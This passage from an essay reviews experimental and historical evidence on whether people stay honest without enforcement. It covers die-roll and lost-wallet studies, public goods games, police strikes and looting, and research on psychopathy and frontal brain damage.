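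A default in these experiments is also only a tendency in one task. Students who cheated in the first half of the picture task usually cheated in the second, but the halves were about 15 minutes apart, and a student who lies about a cartoon for 20 cents may be honest about his taxes. The size of the lie also mattered. In the original scanner study, participants cheated on 36 per cent of the pairs where they had to invent one difference and on 16 per cent of those where they had to invent two. Many were evidently willing to stretch the truth only a little, so even one person's first impulse may depend on how big the lie is.

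## What do people do when nobody can catch or punish them?

Plato wrote about what people do when they can't be punished long before anyone ran experiments on it. In the *Republic*, a young man called Glaucon challenges Socrates to show that it is really better to be just than unjust. He tells of a shepherd, an ancestor of Gyges of Lydia, who finds a gold ring that makes him invisible when he turns it on his finger. The shepherd seduces the queen, kills the king and takes the throne. Glaucon then imagines giving such a ring to a just man and another to an unjust one. He predicts that both would steal whatever they liked, and says this would prove that nobody is just willingly.

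In the conclusion of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume described a more realistic character, a "sensible knave" who has no magic ring. He agrees that honesty is usually the best policy, but he "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions". He cheats only when it will add a good deal to his fortune and do little damage to society.

Hume admitted that he could not easily satisfy anyone who thought the knave's reasoning needed an answer. He pointed out that knaves often get caught because they plan to cheat in moderation but eventually give in to a large temptation. However, this only gives a knave reason to cheat more carefully. Hume's main reply was that even a successful knave gives up his peace of mind and his good opinion of himself for "worthless toys and gewgaws". This reply will only move someone who would think less of himself for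 cheating, and *Hume's Ethics* (2023) notes that it is debatable whether the reply is fully satisfactory.

Glaucon thinks everyone is like the knave, but Hume thinks most people have an internal constraint that works whether or not anyone is watching.

### Rolling a die in private

The die-roll experiments on haste and honesty used a method from Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in which reporting a 1 to 5 earns that many Swiss francs and reporting a 6 earns nothing. The experimenter cannot see the die, so participants can claim 5 francs without risk of being caught. But honest people would claim 2.5 francs on average, and people who cared only about money would claim 5, so the average claim shows how much the group lied.

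*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016, revised 2019) combines 90 studies of this kind, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. It puts reports from different games on one scale, where 0 is the average for honest reporting and 1 is the highest possible claim. The average report was 0.234, equivalent to claiming about 3.1 francs on the original die task (2.5 + 0.234 × 2.5). On average, participants therefore gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

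We can't tell from this average how many people were honest. It would be the same if 23 per cent of people always claimed the maximum and the rest told the truth, or if nearly everyone exaggerated a little. Some people did exaggerate only a little. In almost all of the die studies, people reported the second-highest number more often than expected by chance, although the highest paid more and was just as safe to report.

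Larger prizes made very little difference. The maximum gain from lying ranged from a few cents to $50, and each extra dollar changed the average by no more than 0.005 on the scale. Abeler and colleagues infer that still larger prizes are unlikely to make everyone lie, but that goes beyond their data. The shepherd got a kingdom, and someone who wouldn't lie for $50 might well lie for a year's wages.

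In most of these studies, the money people gained by lying came from the researchers. In nearly a dozen others, it came from another participant, and people behaved very similarly.

### Honest, or anxious to look honest?

A participant in a die-roll study can't be punished for lying, but when he reports a 5, the experimenter may well suspect him of it. In new experiments with more than 1,600 people, Abeler and colleagues tested whether this suspicion matters.

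In one experiment, participants drew from an urn and reported whether they had drawn the outcome that paid more. A claim to have won looked more suspicious when 10 per cent of the draws were winners than when 60 per cent were. The estimated share of losers who claimed to have won was almost 30 percentage points higher in the 60 per cent case. Because the lie and the gain from it were the same in both cases, the odds should not have mattered if people disliked only the act of lying.

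In another experiment, a computer made the draw, so the researchers could see the true result. They also took steps to reassure participants that lying would not have consequences such as exclusion from later experiments. Participants lied less than when the draw was private. Abeler and colleagues conclude that people want both to be honest and to look honest, and they could not explain their results with either motive alone.

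People's wish to look honest weakens the die-roll studies as a test of Glaucon's prediction, because a man with the ring does not have to worry about looking like a thief. But that wish cannot explain all the results. If people cared only about the experimenter's opinion, in theory they should often all settle on the same report, and they never do. Also, someone who rolls a 6 and reports it goes home with nothing, which is a lot to give up for a stranger's good opinion. So the studies are good evidence that many people stay honest without any threat of punishment, but weaker evidence that they would do so without any thought of reputation.

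### How many are honest, and does it depend on the country?

Gächter and Schulz, in *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies*, gave the die task to 2,568 students in 23 countries and estimated how many belonged to each type. Hardly anyone lies to earn nothing, so those who report a 6 are almost certainly honest. Honest people roll a 6 one time in six, so multiplying the share of 6s by six gives an estimate of the share who are fully honest. Some of those who report a 5 actually rolled one, and subtracting them gives an estimate of those who would claim the maximum whatever they rolled. On average across the countries, about 49 per cent of students were fully honest and 16 per cent would claim the maximum regardless of their roll.

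The remaining third or so seem to have bent the rules. Participants rolled the die twice and had to report the first roll. Someone who reports the better of the two rolls is cheating, but he can tell himself he did roll that number. If everyone did this, the average claim would be 3.47. The countries' actual averages ranged from 2.96 to 3.96, and many were close to 3.47.

Gächter and Schulz compared these results with an index of corruption, tax evasion and political fraud in each country. Students claimed 3.53 on average in countries where rule-breaking was common and 3.17 where it was rarer. Countries with more rule-breaking had fewer fully honest students, but not reliably more students who claimed the maximum every time. If rule-breaking in a society affects its young people, it apparently leads otherwise honest people to bend the rules, not to lie as much as they can.

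The researchers used an index from at least eight years earlier, so the students could not have caused the corruption it measured. But something else, such as poverty, may affect both corruption and the students' honesty. The estimates for individual countries are also rough. With about 110 students in each, the share of fully honest people could easily be off by 15 percentage points, and the reported range, from 4 to 87 per cent, is probably wider than the true one. The averages are more reliable, and they suggest that Glaucon was wrong about roughly half of these students and right about one in six, at least where the prize was small.

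### Seventeen thousand lost wallets

Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, in *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), tested people who, unlike students in a cubicle, did not know they were in an experiment. Their assistants went into banks, hotels, post offices, museums, police stations and similar places in 355 cities in 40 countries. Each handed a wallet to an employee at the counter, said he had found it in the street and was in a hurry, and left. The 17,303 wallets were transparent cases that held a key, a shopping list and business cards with the owner's email address. Some also held money, usually the equivalent of $13.45. The researchers recorded whether anyone wrote to the owner within 100 days.

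| Money in the wallet | Reported, 40 countries | Reported, US, UK and Poland |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 46% |
| $13.45 | 51% | 61% |
| $94.15 | not tested | 72% |

Employees in 38 of the 40 countries were more likely to report a wallet with money in it than an empty one. But when the researchers asked 299 people to predict the American results, on average they expected reporting to fall from 73 per cent for an empty wallet to 55 per cent for one with $94.15. A group of 279 leading economists expected the amount to make little difference.

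Cohn and colleagues think that keeping money makes people feel like thieves, and that this feeling grows with the amount. In surveys, people said that failing to return a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money. Employees were also 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with a key than one with the same money and no key. Because a key is useful only to its owner, this suggests a different motive, which is concern for the owner. The result is some of the best evidence that concern for a stranger affects how people behave outside the laboratory.

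Money had about the same effect whether or not there were cameras or other people nearby, and whatever the local law on lost property, which is evidence against fear of getting caught as the explanation. The researchers also collected some of the reported wallets and got back more than 98 per cent of the money. However, every recipient was at work, and a stranger had just seen him take the wallet. A bank clerk who pockets a customer's cash may lose his job, and he has more to fear if the wallet holds $94 than if it is empty. Ethics Unwrapped adds that employees may have followed the example of the research assistant who handed in the wallet, since he had apparently just decided not to keep the money himself. Someone who found a wallet while alone on an empty street would have no witness and no example to follow.

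An unreported wallet was not necessarily stolen. Employees did not report 60 per cent of the wallets without money, although they had almost nothing to gain by keeping them. Many probably put the wallet in a drawer and forgot about it, or did not think it was their job to find the owner. The experiment therefore measures willingness to take some trouble for a stranger as well as moral restraint.

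### Is an unsent email dishonest?

Reporting rates ranged from 14 to 76 per cent across countries, and China's was among the lowest. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) objected that people can be honest without sending an email. They repeated the experiment in China and also went back for the wallets. Employees sent emails about as often as in the original study, but the researchers recovered far more wallets than employees had emailed about. Many employees had evidently kept the wallet safe and waited for the owner.

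Tannenbaum, Maréchal and Cohn responded for the original team in *Additional Details for "A Closer Look at Civic Honesty in Collectivist Cultures"*. Their reanalysis shows that about 78 per cent of the 496 wallets came back, and that money was missing from about 10 per cent of the recovered wallets that had held any. So roughly 70 per cent of the wallets with money came back with the money still in them (0.78 × 0.90). They still think emails are the better measure, because money was missing from 13 per cent of the wallets that employees returned without emailing first, compared with 5 per cent of those returned after an email. That difference could be due to chance, and even at 13 per cent, most employees who returned a wallet without emailing had left the money in it.

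Keeping a wallet is much harder when someone comes back to the counter and asks for it, so some employees who handed it over might have kept it otherwise. The recovery rate therefore overestimates honesty without enforcement, and the email rate underestimates it.

Yang and colleagues also argued that people in more collectivist parts of China, where individuals put more weight on the group, were more likely to keep wallets safe, but this result came from a statistical mistake. They measured collectivism by the share of farmland planted with rice. Their analysis already included a separate term for each city, which accounted for every difference between cities, so the rice measure could not add anything. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that they could make the effect of rice positive or negative by changing which city they used as the baseline. Without the city terms, the effect was not significant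 in any of the 4,400 versions of the analysis they tried. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *A bizarre failure in the review process at PNAS* (2024), agreed that this was a mistake but took no position on honesty in China.

Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized studies in China show that studying and promoting civic honesty needs to consider local norms*, adapted the wallet experiment for online and field studies in China. They found that the psychology behind reporting a lost wallet is somewhat different there. Not emailing a wallet's owner can mean different things in different places, so the ranking of countries is a poor guide to which people are most honest. The evidence for the effect of money is stronger because it comes from comparing wallets within the same country.

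### Why contributions collapse

Returning a wallet takes only one honest person, but many rules, such as those on paying taxes or sharing a fishery, work only if most people follow them. Economists study these situations with public goods games. Suppose four players each have 20 tokens. They can keep their tokens or put them into a common project, and every player receives 0.4 tokens for each token in the project, whoever put it there. A player who contributes one token gets back 0.4 and so loses 0.6, but the group receives 1.6 in total.

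| What the players do | Each contributor ends with | Each non-contributor ends with |
|---|---|---|
| All four contribute 20 | 32 | – |
| Three contribute 20, one contributes nothing | 24 | 44 |
| One contributes 20, three contribute nothing | 8 | 28 |
| Nobody contributes | – | 20 |

A player earns 12 more tokens by keeping all his tokens than by contributing them all, whatever the others do. But if everyone keeps everything, each player ends with 20 tokens, instead of the 32 each would have if everyone contributed everything. Players usually contribute about half of their tokens in the first round, so most are not purely selfish. Contributions fall in later rounds, often to very little by the tenth.

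This does not necessarily mean that everyone becomes selfish. Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr (2001), in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, asked 44 students how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others. About half would give more if the others did, and about 30 per cent would give nothing in any case. Suppose a group has one player who never gives and three who each match the average of the other players in the previous round. If the three start by giving 12 tokens, each gives (12 + 12 + 0)/3 = 8 in the next round. They then give 5.3, then 3.6, and by the tenth round about a third of a token, so one selfish player can bring contributions close to zero even when most of the group is willing to cooperate.

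In *Why Free Ride?*, James Andreoni (1988) unexpectedly restarted the game after ten rounds, and contributions went back up, at least for a while. If players had been giving less only because they had learned that contributing loses money, they would have had no reason to give more after the restart.

### What punishment does

Fehr and Gächter (2002) added punishment to the game in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*. After each round, players saw what the others had contributed and could pay to reduce another player's earnings. Each token a player spent took three from the person he punished. In the example with one non-contributor, the three contributors could spend two tokens each to cut his earnings from 44 to 26, which is less than the 32 he would have earned by contributing. But each contributor would end with 22 tokens instead of 24, and since no two players ever met again, none of them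 could expect to benefit if he contributed more later.

A selfish player would therefore never punish anyone, and everyone would know it. Yet more than four in five of the 240 players punished someone at least once, mostly people who had contributed less than average. About three-quarters of players contributed at least 15 of their 20 tokens in the last round with punishment, while about three-quarters contributed five or fewer in the last round without it. Why people would have evolved to punish at their own expense is a separate question.

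These results only partly fit Hobbes's view. Cooperation failed without enforcement, but the players enforced the rule themselves, at a personal loss, without a sovereign. Punishment deters selfish people, and it also assures the others that they will not be the only ones giving. Many of them wanted to give in the first place.

Punishment doesn't always increase cooperation. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same game with students in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*. In some cities, players often punished people who had given at least as much as they had. Some were probably taking revenge for earlier punishment, and others may have resented people who made them look stingy. Where this was most common, the chance to punish did little to raise contributions. Average contributions with punishment were 18 tokens in Boston and 17.7 in Copenhagen,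 but 11.7 in Samara and 9.9 in Muscat, according to figures Gächter and Schulz (2016) presented in a World Bank talk. Herrmann and colleagues found more punishment of contributors in places where people trusted the law less and were more willing to excuse tax evasion and fare dodging. Enforcement therefore seems to work best where people have already learned a shared norm about who deserves punishment.

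### Giving that people would rather avoid

Even when nobody enforces generosity, people may give because the situation is awkward. In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide some money with another, who has no say. Many people give something, and researchers once took this as fairly direct evidence of unselfishness. Later experiments let players avoid the situation.

In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang, 2007), players chose between $6 for themselves and $1 for another person, or $5 each. About three-quarters chose the equal split. The researchers then hid the other person's payoffs, so taking $6 might hurt or help that person. Players could reveal the payoffs for free by clicking a button, but nearly half did not. When the hidden payoffs were the same as before, only about four in ten chose the equal split. The groups were small, but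 *Ignorance by Choice* (Linh Vu and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis of many later studies, found the same tendency. About 40 per cent of people avoided the information, and people were roughly 16 percentage points less likely to act generously when they could avoid it.

In *What You Don't Know Won't Hurt Me* (2006), Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes had players decide how to split $10 with another person, then offered them $9 to leave without the other person ever hearing about the game. A selfish player should prefer to stay and keep all $10, while one who wants the other person to have something should prefer to stay, keep $9 and give away $1. But about a third took the $9 and left. Almost nobody did so when the other person would not have learned about the game anyway. The players who left wanted to avoid disappointing the other person, and did not much mind whether that person got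 any money.

Social pressure explains a good part of door-to-door giving, but not all of it. For *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (2012), Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier sent fundraisers to homes near Chicago. When a flyer announced the visit a day ahead and let people tick a box to decline it, donations fell by between 28 and 42 per cent, and most of the lost gifts were small.

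List (2007) varied players' options in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*. When players could only give or keep money, 71 per cent gave something. When they could also take $1 from the other person, 35 per cent gave, and when they could take up to $5, 10 per cent did. Players seem to judge their behaviour by the options they have, so a person who can take $5 and takes nothing may already feel generous.

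The last version of List's experiment comes closer to testing moral restraint. Both players first earned their money by working. About two-thirds of the players who could take money from the other then neither gave any nor took what the other had earned. The experiments on avoidable giving are therefore good evidence that people give less when they can avoid giving without embarrassment, but not that most people would steal under the same conditions.

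### When the police stop work

Police strikes offer some evidence of how people behave when they are less likely to be caught. In Montreal, officers walked out on 7 October 1969. Steven Pinker, who was a teenager in the city and an anarchist until that day, describes the result in *The Blank Slate* (2002). The first bank robbery came within hours. By the end of the day, robbers had hit six banks, looters had emptied about a hundred shops, taxi drivers had burned the garage of a company that competed with them for airport passengers, and someone had shot a provincial police officer dead.

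Pinker took this as a refutation of his anarchism, and it does show that a large city needs some enforcement, but it is poor evidence about most people. Montreal had over a million residents, so if ten people looted each of the hundred shops, fewer than one in a thousand residents took part. The worst violence also grew out of the taxi drivers' old quarrel with that company.

Later strikes in South America were bloodier. In December 2013, looters attacked hundreds of shops in the Argentine city of Córdoba after the police stopped work, and strikes and looting spread to other provinces. In February 2017, relatives of the military police in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo blocked the barracks gates, and patrols stopped for about three weeks. The police union counted more than 100 killings in the first week, several times the usual number. Many appeared to be gang reprisals. Ordinary people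 mostly stayed indoors, perhaps as much from fear as from virtue.

A longer lapse in policing gives a better idea of which crimes the police prevent. In September 1944 the German occupiers arrested the Danish police force, and a weak, unarmed guard replaced it for the rest of the war. According to Johannes Andenaes's *The General Preventive Effects of Punishment* (1966), robberies in Copenhagen rose from about ten a month to more than a hundred, and thefts also rose steeply. Fraud and embezzlement did not rise noticeably. Victims of those crimes usually know who did it, so offenders still risked a lawsuit, dismissal or disgrace. Even at the higher rate, a few hundred people could have committed all the robberies.

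*Police Strikes and Conventional Crime* (Erdwin Pfuhl, 1983) found much less change. Pfuhl compared reported crime before, during and after strikes in 11 American cities in the 1970s, and found no significant or consistent increase. Supervisors and officers from other forces usually covered for the strikers, so some enforcement continued. Victims may also have seen no point in reporting crimes during a strike. The results are therefore evidence that a short strike need not cause chaos, but not that police make no difference.

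### Blackouts, floods and hurricanes

New York lost its electricity in November 1965 and again in July 1977. There was very little looting in 1965. In 1977, looters damaged or emptied about 1,600 shops, and the police arrested more than 3,000 people. Darkness alone cannot explain the difference. The first blackout began in the late afternoon, when shopkeepers were still in their shops, and the second began after they had gone home. By 1977 the city was also close to bankruptcy and unemployment was high, and the blackout came during a heatwave. About seven million people lived in the city, so Wilson's remark that most people do not loot even when order breaks down is true of both nights.

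Russell Dynes and Enrico Quarantelli, who spent years studying how people behave in disasters, reported in *Property Norms and Looting* (1970) that looting after natural disasters was rare, and that the few looters were usually outsiders who acted alone and in secret. In the American riots of the 1960s, looting was common and open, and local people did it together, often with their neighbours' approval. Dynes and Quarantelli concluded that rioters had temporarily changed their view of who was entitled to the goods. If so, a norm keeps people from looting even without police, but it can break down when enough neighbours stop following it, much as contributions to a public goods game fall when other players stop contributing.

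News reports often exaggerate disorder. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, officials and journalists described murders and mass violence in the Superdome, a stadium where thousands had taken shelter. Searchers later found six bodies there, and none appeared to be a murder victim. People did loot elsewhere in the city, but some of the looting was for food and water, and it is hard to call a thirsty person a thief for taking bottled water from an abandoned shop.

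Quarantelli accepted that there were exceptions. After Hurricane Hugo struck the Caribbean island of St Croix in 1989, residents looted shops widely, and some police officers joined in. He pointed to the island's deep inequality and corrupt police before the storm. Most disasters are also an easier test of restraint than Glaucon's ring, because survivors are usually among neighbours who know them and have just been through the same danger, and they expect the police to return within days.

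## What happens when moral feeling or self-control is missing?

Hume's sensible knave has plenty of self-control and no concern for the people he cheats. A few real people resemble him. Others seem to have the concern but lack the self-control. After an injury or disease at the front of the brain, they can say that stealing is wrong and still steal sweets from a shop. Unlike police strikes, which remove an external constraint, these cases involve people who lack something internal. They therefore bear on two senses of "default": whether restraint takes effort and whether its motive is unselfish.

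Psychopathy is a lasting pattern of low empathy and guilt, often with antisocial behaviour. Researchers usually measure it in prisoners with a checklist of 20 items, each scored from 0 to 2, and often count a total of 30 or more as psychopathy. Some items concern feelings, such as a lack of remorse, but others concern impulsiveness and past offences. A high scorer may therefore lack self-control as well as sympathy. These studies also tend to miss people who feel little for others but have stayed out of prison.

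However, many people with psychopathy can plan. Michael Woodworth and Stephen Porter (2002) examined killings by 125 Canadian offenders. About 93 per cent of killings by psychopathic offenders were mainly a means to something else, such as money, compared with 48 per cent of those by the other offenders.

### Blair's account of psychopathy

The British psychologist James Blair argued in the 1990s that signs of distress normally inhibit aggression. He took the idea from research on animals such as dogs, which often stop attacking when an opponent bares its throat. According to Metapsychology's review of *The Psychopath*, a book Blair co-wrote, he thought that many mammals share an innate mechanism that makes another animal's distress unpleasant to them.

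In children, the mechanism would work through learning. When a toddler hits another child, as most toddlers do without being taught, the other child cries. The toddler finds the crying unpleasant, and after a few times, even the thought of hitting becomes unpleasant. *Neurobiological basis of psychopathy* describes the victim's distress as the punishment. A child who doesn't mind the crying never learns this aversion to hitting.

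If Blair is right, people dislike others' distress without being taught to, and the restraint that grows out of this dislike is learned, though not necessarily from adults. But someone can dislike the sound of crying without caring about the child who cries. Blair's mechanism could work even if the onlooker at the well wanted only to avoid the sound of the screams, which Mencius said was not the onlooker's only motive.

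Blair and his colleagues (1997) tested part of the theory by showing photographs to 18 psychopathic prisoners and 18 other prisoners while measuring how much they sweated. The psychopathic group reacted less to pictures of people in distress but about as much as the others to threatening pictures. This is evidence against a general lack of emotion in the psychopathic group, but a weaker reaction to a photograph doesn't show that someone would attack a real person.

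The main rival theory is that people with psychopathy feel too little fear to learn from punishment. *Applying a cognitive neuroscience perspective to the disorder of psychopathy* (Blair, 2005) compares Blair's own theory with this one and two others. Blair's theory and the fear theory are hard to separate. When an interviewer asked a psychopathic sex offender in prison why he hadn't empathised with his frightened victims, he answered, "I've been frightened myself, and it wasn't unpleasant." If he was sincere, he may have failed to understand their fear because his own was so mild.

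The response to distress may also be weak rather than absent. In *Psychopathy and aggression*, Maretti cites a 2009 study in which making a victim's distress more obvious overcame this weakness in children with psychopathic traits. Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) showed 18 psychopathic offenders films of hands touching lovingly or causing pain. The offenders' brains responded less than those of 26 other men, but the difference shrank when the researchers told the men to try to feel what the people in the films felt. The offenders may be able to empathize when they try, even if they don't do so by default. But the samples were small, and the instruction may only have made the men pay more attention.

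### Children with callous-unemotional traits

Psychologists use the term "callous-unemotional traits" for little guilt, little empathy and shallow emotion in children, and avoid calling the children psychopaths. Essi Viding and colleagues (2005) analysed teachers' ratings of 3,687 pairs of seven-year-old British twins. Genes accounted for about two-thirds of the difference between children with extremely high scores on these traits and the rest.

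Parents still seem to matter. Luke Hyde and colleagues (2016) followed 561 adopted children and found that those whose biological mothers had a history of severe antisocial behaviour showed more callous behaviour at 27 months. The link disappeared when the adoptive mother often praised and encouraged the child. This is better evidence about upbringing than most studies offer, because the adoptive parents had not passed on their genes to the children. The results suggest that some children need more help than others to develop concern for people.

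### Do people with psychopathy know what is wrong?

Even three-year-olds distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. They say talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but pulling someone's hair is wrong whatever the teacher says. Blair (1995) tested ten psychopathic patients and ten other patients in British secure hospitals on this, and the psychopathic group did not reliably make the distinction. They were also less likely to mention the victim's suffering when explaining why an act was wrong.

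Oddly, the psychopaths were too strict. *Psychopaths and blame* explains that they tended to say that breaking any rule was wrong, even with permission. Blair thought they answered this way because they could not tell the two kinds of rule apart and wanted to seem reformed. But a patient who hopes for release has a reason to condemn everything even if he knows the difference.

Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) ruled out the strategy of condemning everything by telling 109 prisoners that half of the acts on a list would be wrong even without a rule against them, then asking which ones. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did, but intelligence and some individual psychopathic traits did. This test was larger and better than Blair's, and it casts doubt on the claim that people with psychopathy cannot tell right from wrong.

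People with psychopathic traits may differ from others more in what they would do than in what they judge to be right. One study's title states its main result: *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*. Another study, *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, separated two kinds of harm that earlier research had combined, and found that psychopathic traits affected judgements about causing distress. Knowledge of social norms is probably not entirely normal either. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review, describes an online survey in which people with more psychopathic traits differed both in what they thought society would accept and in what they accepted themselves.

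### Frontal injuries in adulthood and infancy

The best-known adult patient is an accountant called EVR in the medical literature. When he was 35, surgeons removed a tumour from the front of his brain. He remained highly intelligent, but he lost several jobs, went bankrupt in a business venture that friends had warned him against, and divorced twice. Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio (1991) found that he solved hypothetical moral and social problems at least as well as healthy people.

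Other patients with similar damage do make unusual moral judgements. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) reported that six people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that is important for emotion, were more willing than others to approve of harming one person to save several. In *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent* (Young, Bechara and colleagues, 2010), patients judged failed attempts to harm someone, including attempted murder, more leniently than healthy people did. Frontal injuries in adults can therefore affect moral understanding as well as the ability to act on it.

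Steven Anderson and colleagues (1999) studied two young adults whose injuries came before they had learned any moral rules. One was run over by a vehicle at 15 months and seemed to recover within days, but by the age of three she responded little to punishment. As a teenager she stole from her family and from other children, lied constantly and attacked people, and when she had a baby she was dangerously insensitive to its needs. The other lost part of his right frontal lobe at three months, when surgeons removed a tumour. He ran up debts, stole clumsily and sometimes assaulted people, and like her he showed no guilt.

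Both patients had normal intelligence and came from stable, middle-class homes with brothers or sisters who behaved normally. But they reasoned about moral problems mainly in terms of avoiding punishment, as children of about ten do. They had apparently never learned what the adult patients had learned before their injuries. Their limited recovery is striking, because young children can often learn to speak even after losing the whole left half of the cerebral cortex.

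Anderson and colleagues had also studied more than 25 people whose frontal injuries occurred in adulthood. These patients' impulsive behavior mostly harmed themselves, and they did not usually steal or attack people. This suggests that the damaged areas matter more for acquiring restraint than for keeping it, perhaps because people who have gone decades without stealing don't need much moral feeling to continue.

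But these are only two cases, and researchers may have heard about them because they behaved so badly. Someone who had the same injury as a baby and grew up honest would have little reason to visit a neurologist. Later cases were similar. The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* describes people with early damage who made more self-serving judgements, including one who thought it would be fine to harm an annoying boss. Anderson's group also compared children with frontal injuries to children with injuries elsewhere in the brain. Only those with frontal injuries showed this pattern of social problems, though its severity varied.

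### Crime in frontotemporal dementia

Behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia gradually destroys the front of the brain, often in people in their fifties or sixties. Unlike Alzheimer's disease, it usually changes behaviour before it affects memory. In *Criminal Behavior in Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, Liljegren, Naasan and colleagues (2015) searched the records of 2,397 patients at a San Francisco clinic for words such as "arrest", "theft" and "violence". They counted only behaviour that began during the illness.

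| Diagnosis | Patients | Any criminal behaviour | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia | 171 | 37% | 15% |
| Semantic variant (loss of word meaning) | 89 | 27% | 12% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 545 | 8% | 1% |

One woman with the behavioural variant emptied bags of rubbish from a moving car because she enjoyed watching each piece bounce on the road. A woman with the semantic variant stole sweets and frozen dinners and took loose change from unlocked cars. The Alzheimer's patients seemed more confused. One, aged 83, left a shop with a pie she had not paid for and said she had forgotten about it.

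Liljegren and colleagues note that people with the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia can sometimes say that their actions were wrong. They think these patients have lost the brain circuits that would have stopped them. But the disease also commonly reduces sympathy, and one patient who kept asking strangers for their telephone numbers told the police he felt no remorse. It is therefore hard to tell whether such patients can't stop themselves or no longer see a reason to.

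The figures are also rough. The clinic may attract patients with unusually bad behaviour, while families may not report embarrassing incidents. The researchers also counted traffic violations and urinating in public as criminal behaviour. However, a comparison in Sweden, where pathologists had confirmed the diagnoses after death, gave a similar result. According to *Neurodegenerative Disorders in Criminal Offending and Cognitive Decline Among Aging Inmates*, 42 per cent of patients with frontotemporal dementia had committed crimes, compared with 15 per cent of those with Alzheimer's.

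Violence follows a different pattern from theft. In San Francisco, about 6 per cent of patients with behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia had been violent, half of them only verbally, compared with 2 per cent of Alzheimer's patients. In a thesis, however, Liljegren concluded that physical aggression was more frequent in Alzheimer's disease than in frontotemporal dementia.

In *Criminal minds in dementia*, Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo (2025) combined 14 studies with 236,360 patients. On average, about half of those with the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia had shown criminal behaviour, most of it minor. In a Finnish study that used police records, people with frontotemporal dementia offended more than the general population in the four years before their diagnosis, but no more than the general population afterwards. They may have become too ill or apathetic to offend. Relatives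 probably also started watching them and took away the car keys, in which case other people's control partly replaced their own.

### Injuries that came before a crime

*Lesion network localization of criminal behavior* (Darby, Horn and colleagues, 2018) collected 17 published cases of people who began to commit crimes after a brain injury. The injuries were in different places, so the researchers asked whether they belonged to one network. They marked each injury on a standard brain map, then used scans of healthy people at rest to find regions whose activity normally rises and falls with activity at the injured spot, or moves in the opposite direction.

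All 17 injured areas were connected to the same brain network. The network included regions involved in making moral decisions, weighing rewards and working out what others think, but not regions involved in cognitive control or empathy. Another 23 cases, in which the injury may not have come before the crime, gave a similar result.

These cases come from published reports, and experts quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed out that doctors tend to write up a case only when they find a link. Most people with injuries in the same places do not become criminals. Michael Fox, one of the researchers, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Harvard researchers intrigued by possible link between brain lesions, criminal behavior* (2017) that nobody yet knew how well the network could predict crime. In *The origins of evil*, another group reanalysed the same 17 injuries using scans of people doing tasks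 instead of resting, and found only weak overlap between the networks for different injuries.

Recent studies have not settled what these patients lost. Miller, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression*, mapped 61 brain injuries that people had suffered before becoming aggressive or irritable. The larger of the two groups they found, with 47 patients, included 25 of the 30 who had committed crimes, and its network closely resembled the one in the earlier crime study. Miller and colleagues took this as evidence of poor self-control, but Darby and colleagues had found no match with cognitive control. Both teams inferred a mental process from a location in the brain, which is as risky here as in the scanner studies of cheating. The studies also shared 29 patients, so their agreement about the network is weaker evidence than it seems.

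A 2025 study by Isaiah Kletenik and colleagues, described in CU Anschutz's *Certain brain injuries may be linked to violent crime*, analysed 17 people who had no criminal record before their brain injuries. The results pointed to damage in a bundle of fibres between the right amygdala, which helps process emotion, and a frontal region involved in complex decisions. Such damage could leave a person able to feel and to plan but less able to use feelings when planning. This would explain why it is so hard to say whether such patients have lost moral feeling or self-control, but 17 cases can only suggest this explanation.

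### A missing motive or a missing brake?

All this evidence suggests that moral restraint depends on a working brain. It is harder to tell whether the damaged parts normally supply good motives or hold back bad ones, because losing either function could lead to theft. But the kind of theft should differ. We would expect someone who has lost only his concern for others to steal when it pays and he is unlikely to get caught, and someone who has lost only his self-control to grab what is in front of him, even in full view, and perhaps be sorry afterwards.

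People with psychopathy who plan their crimes have self-control but lack moral feeling. Their crimes are good evidence that self-control does not produce moral restraint without some concern for others. The woman who stole frozen dinners is better described as lacking self-control, as are Miller's patients, whose aggression was mostly impulsive. But many of these patients showed no remorse, and Anderson's two patients were impulsive and felt no guilt, so neither description fits them completely.

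Losing self-control does not seem to release much wickedness. The patients with dementia who stole mostly took things that anyone might want, such as sweets and small change. About 63 per cent of those with the behavioural variant in San Francisco had no recorded criminal behaviour, and most adults with frontal injuries did not become thieves. If ordinary people were always suppressing a strong wish to rob their neighbours, more of these patients should have started doing it. This fits the Grace hypothesis, that honest people mostly don't feel tempted. But it is not conclusive, because habit and watchful relatives may still restrain these patients, and many of them are too apathetic to want much.

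## Why do ordinary people take part in atrocities?

People who lack remorse or have injured brains are too rare to carry out a massacre by themselves. Large atrocities have involved thousands of soldiers, policemen, clerks and neighbours, most of whom had normal feelings and had never committed a serious crime before. Their participation is the strongest objection to the idea that people are naturally good.

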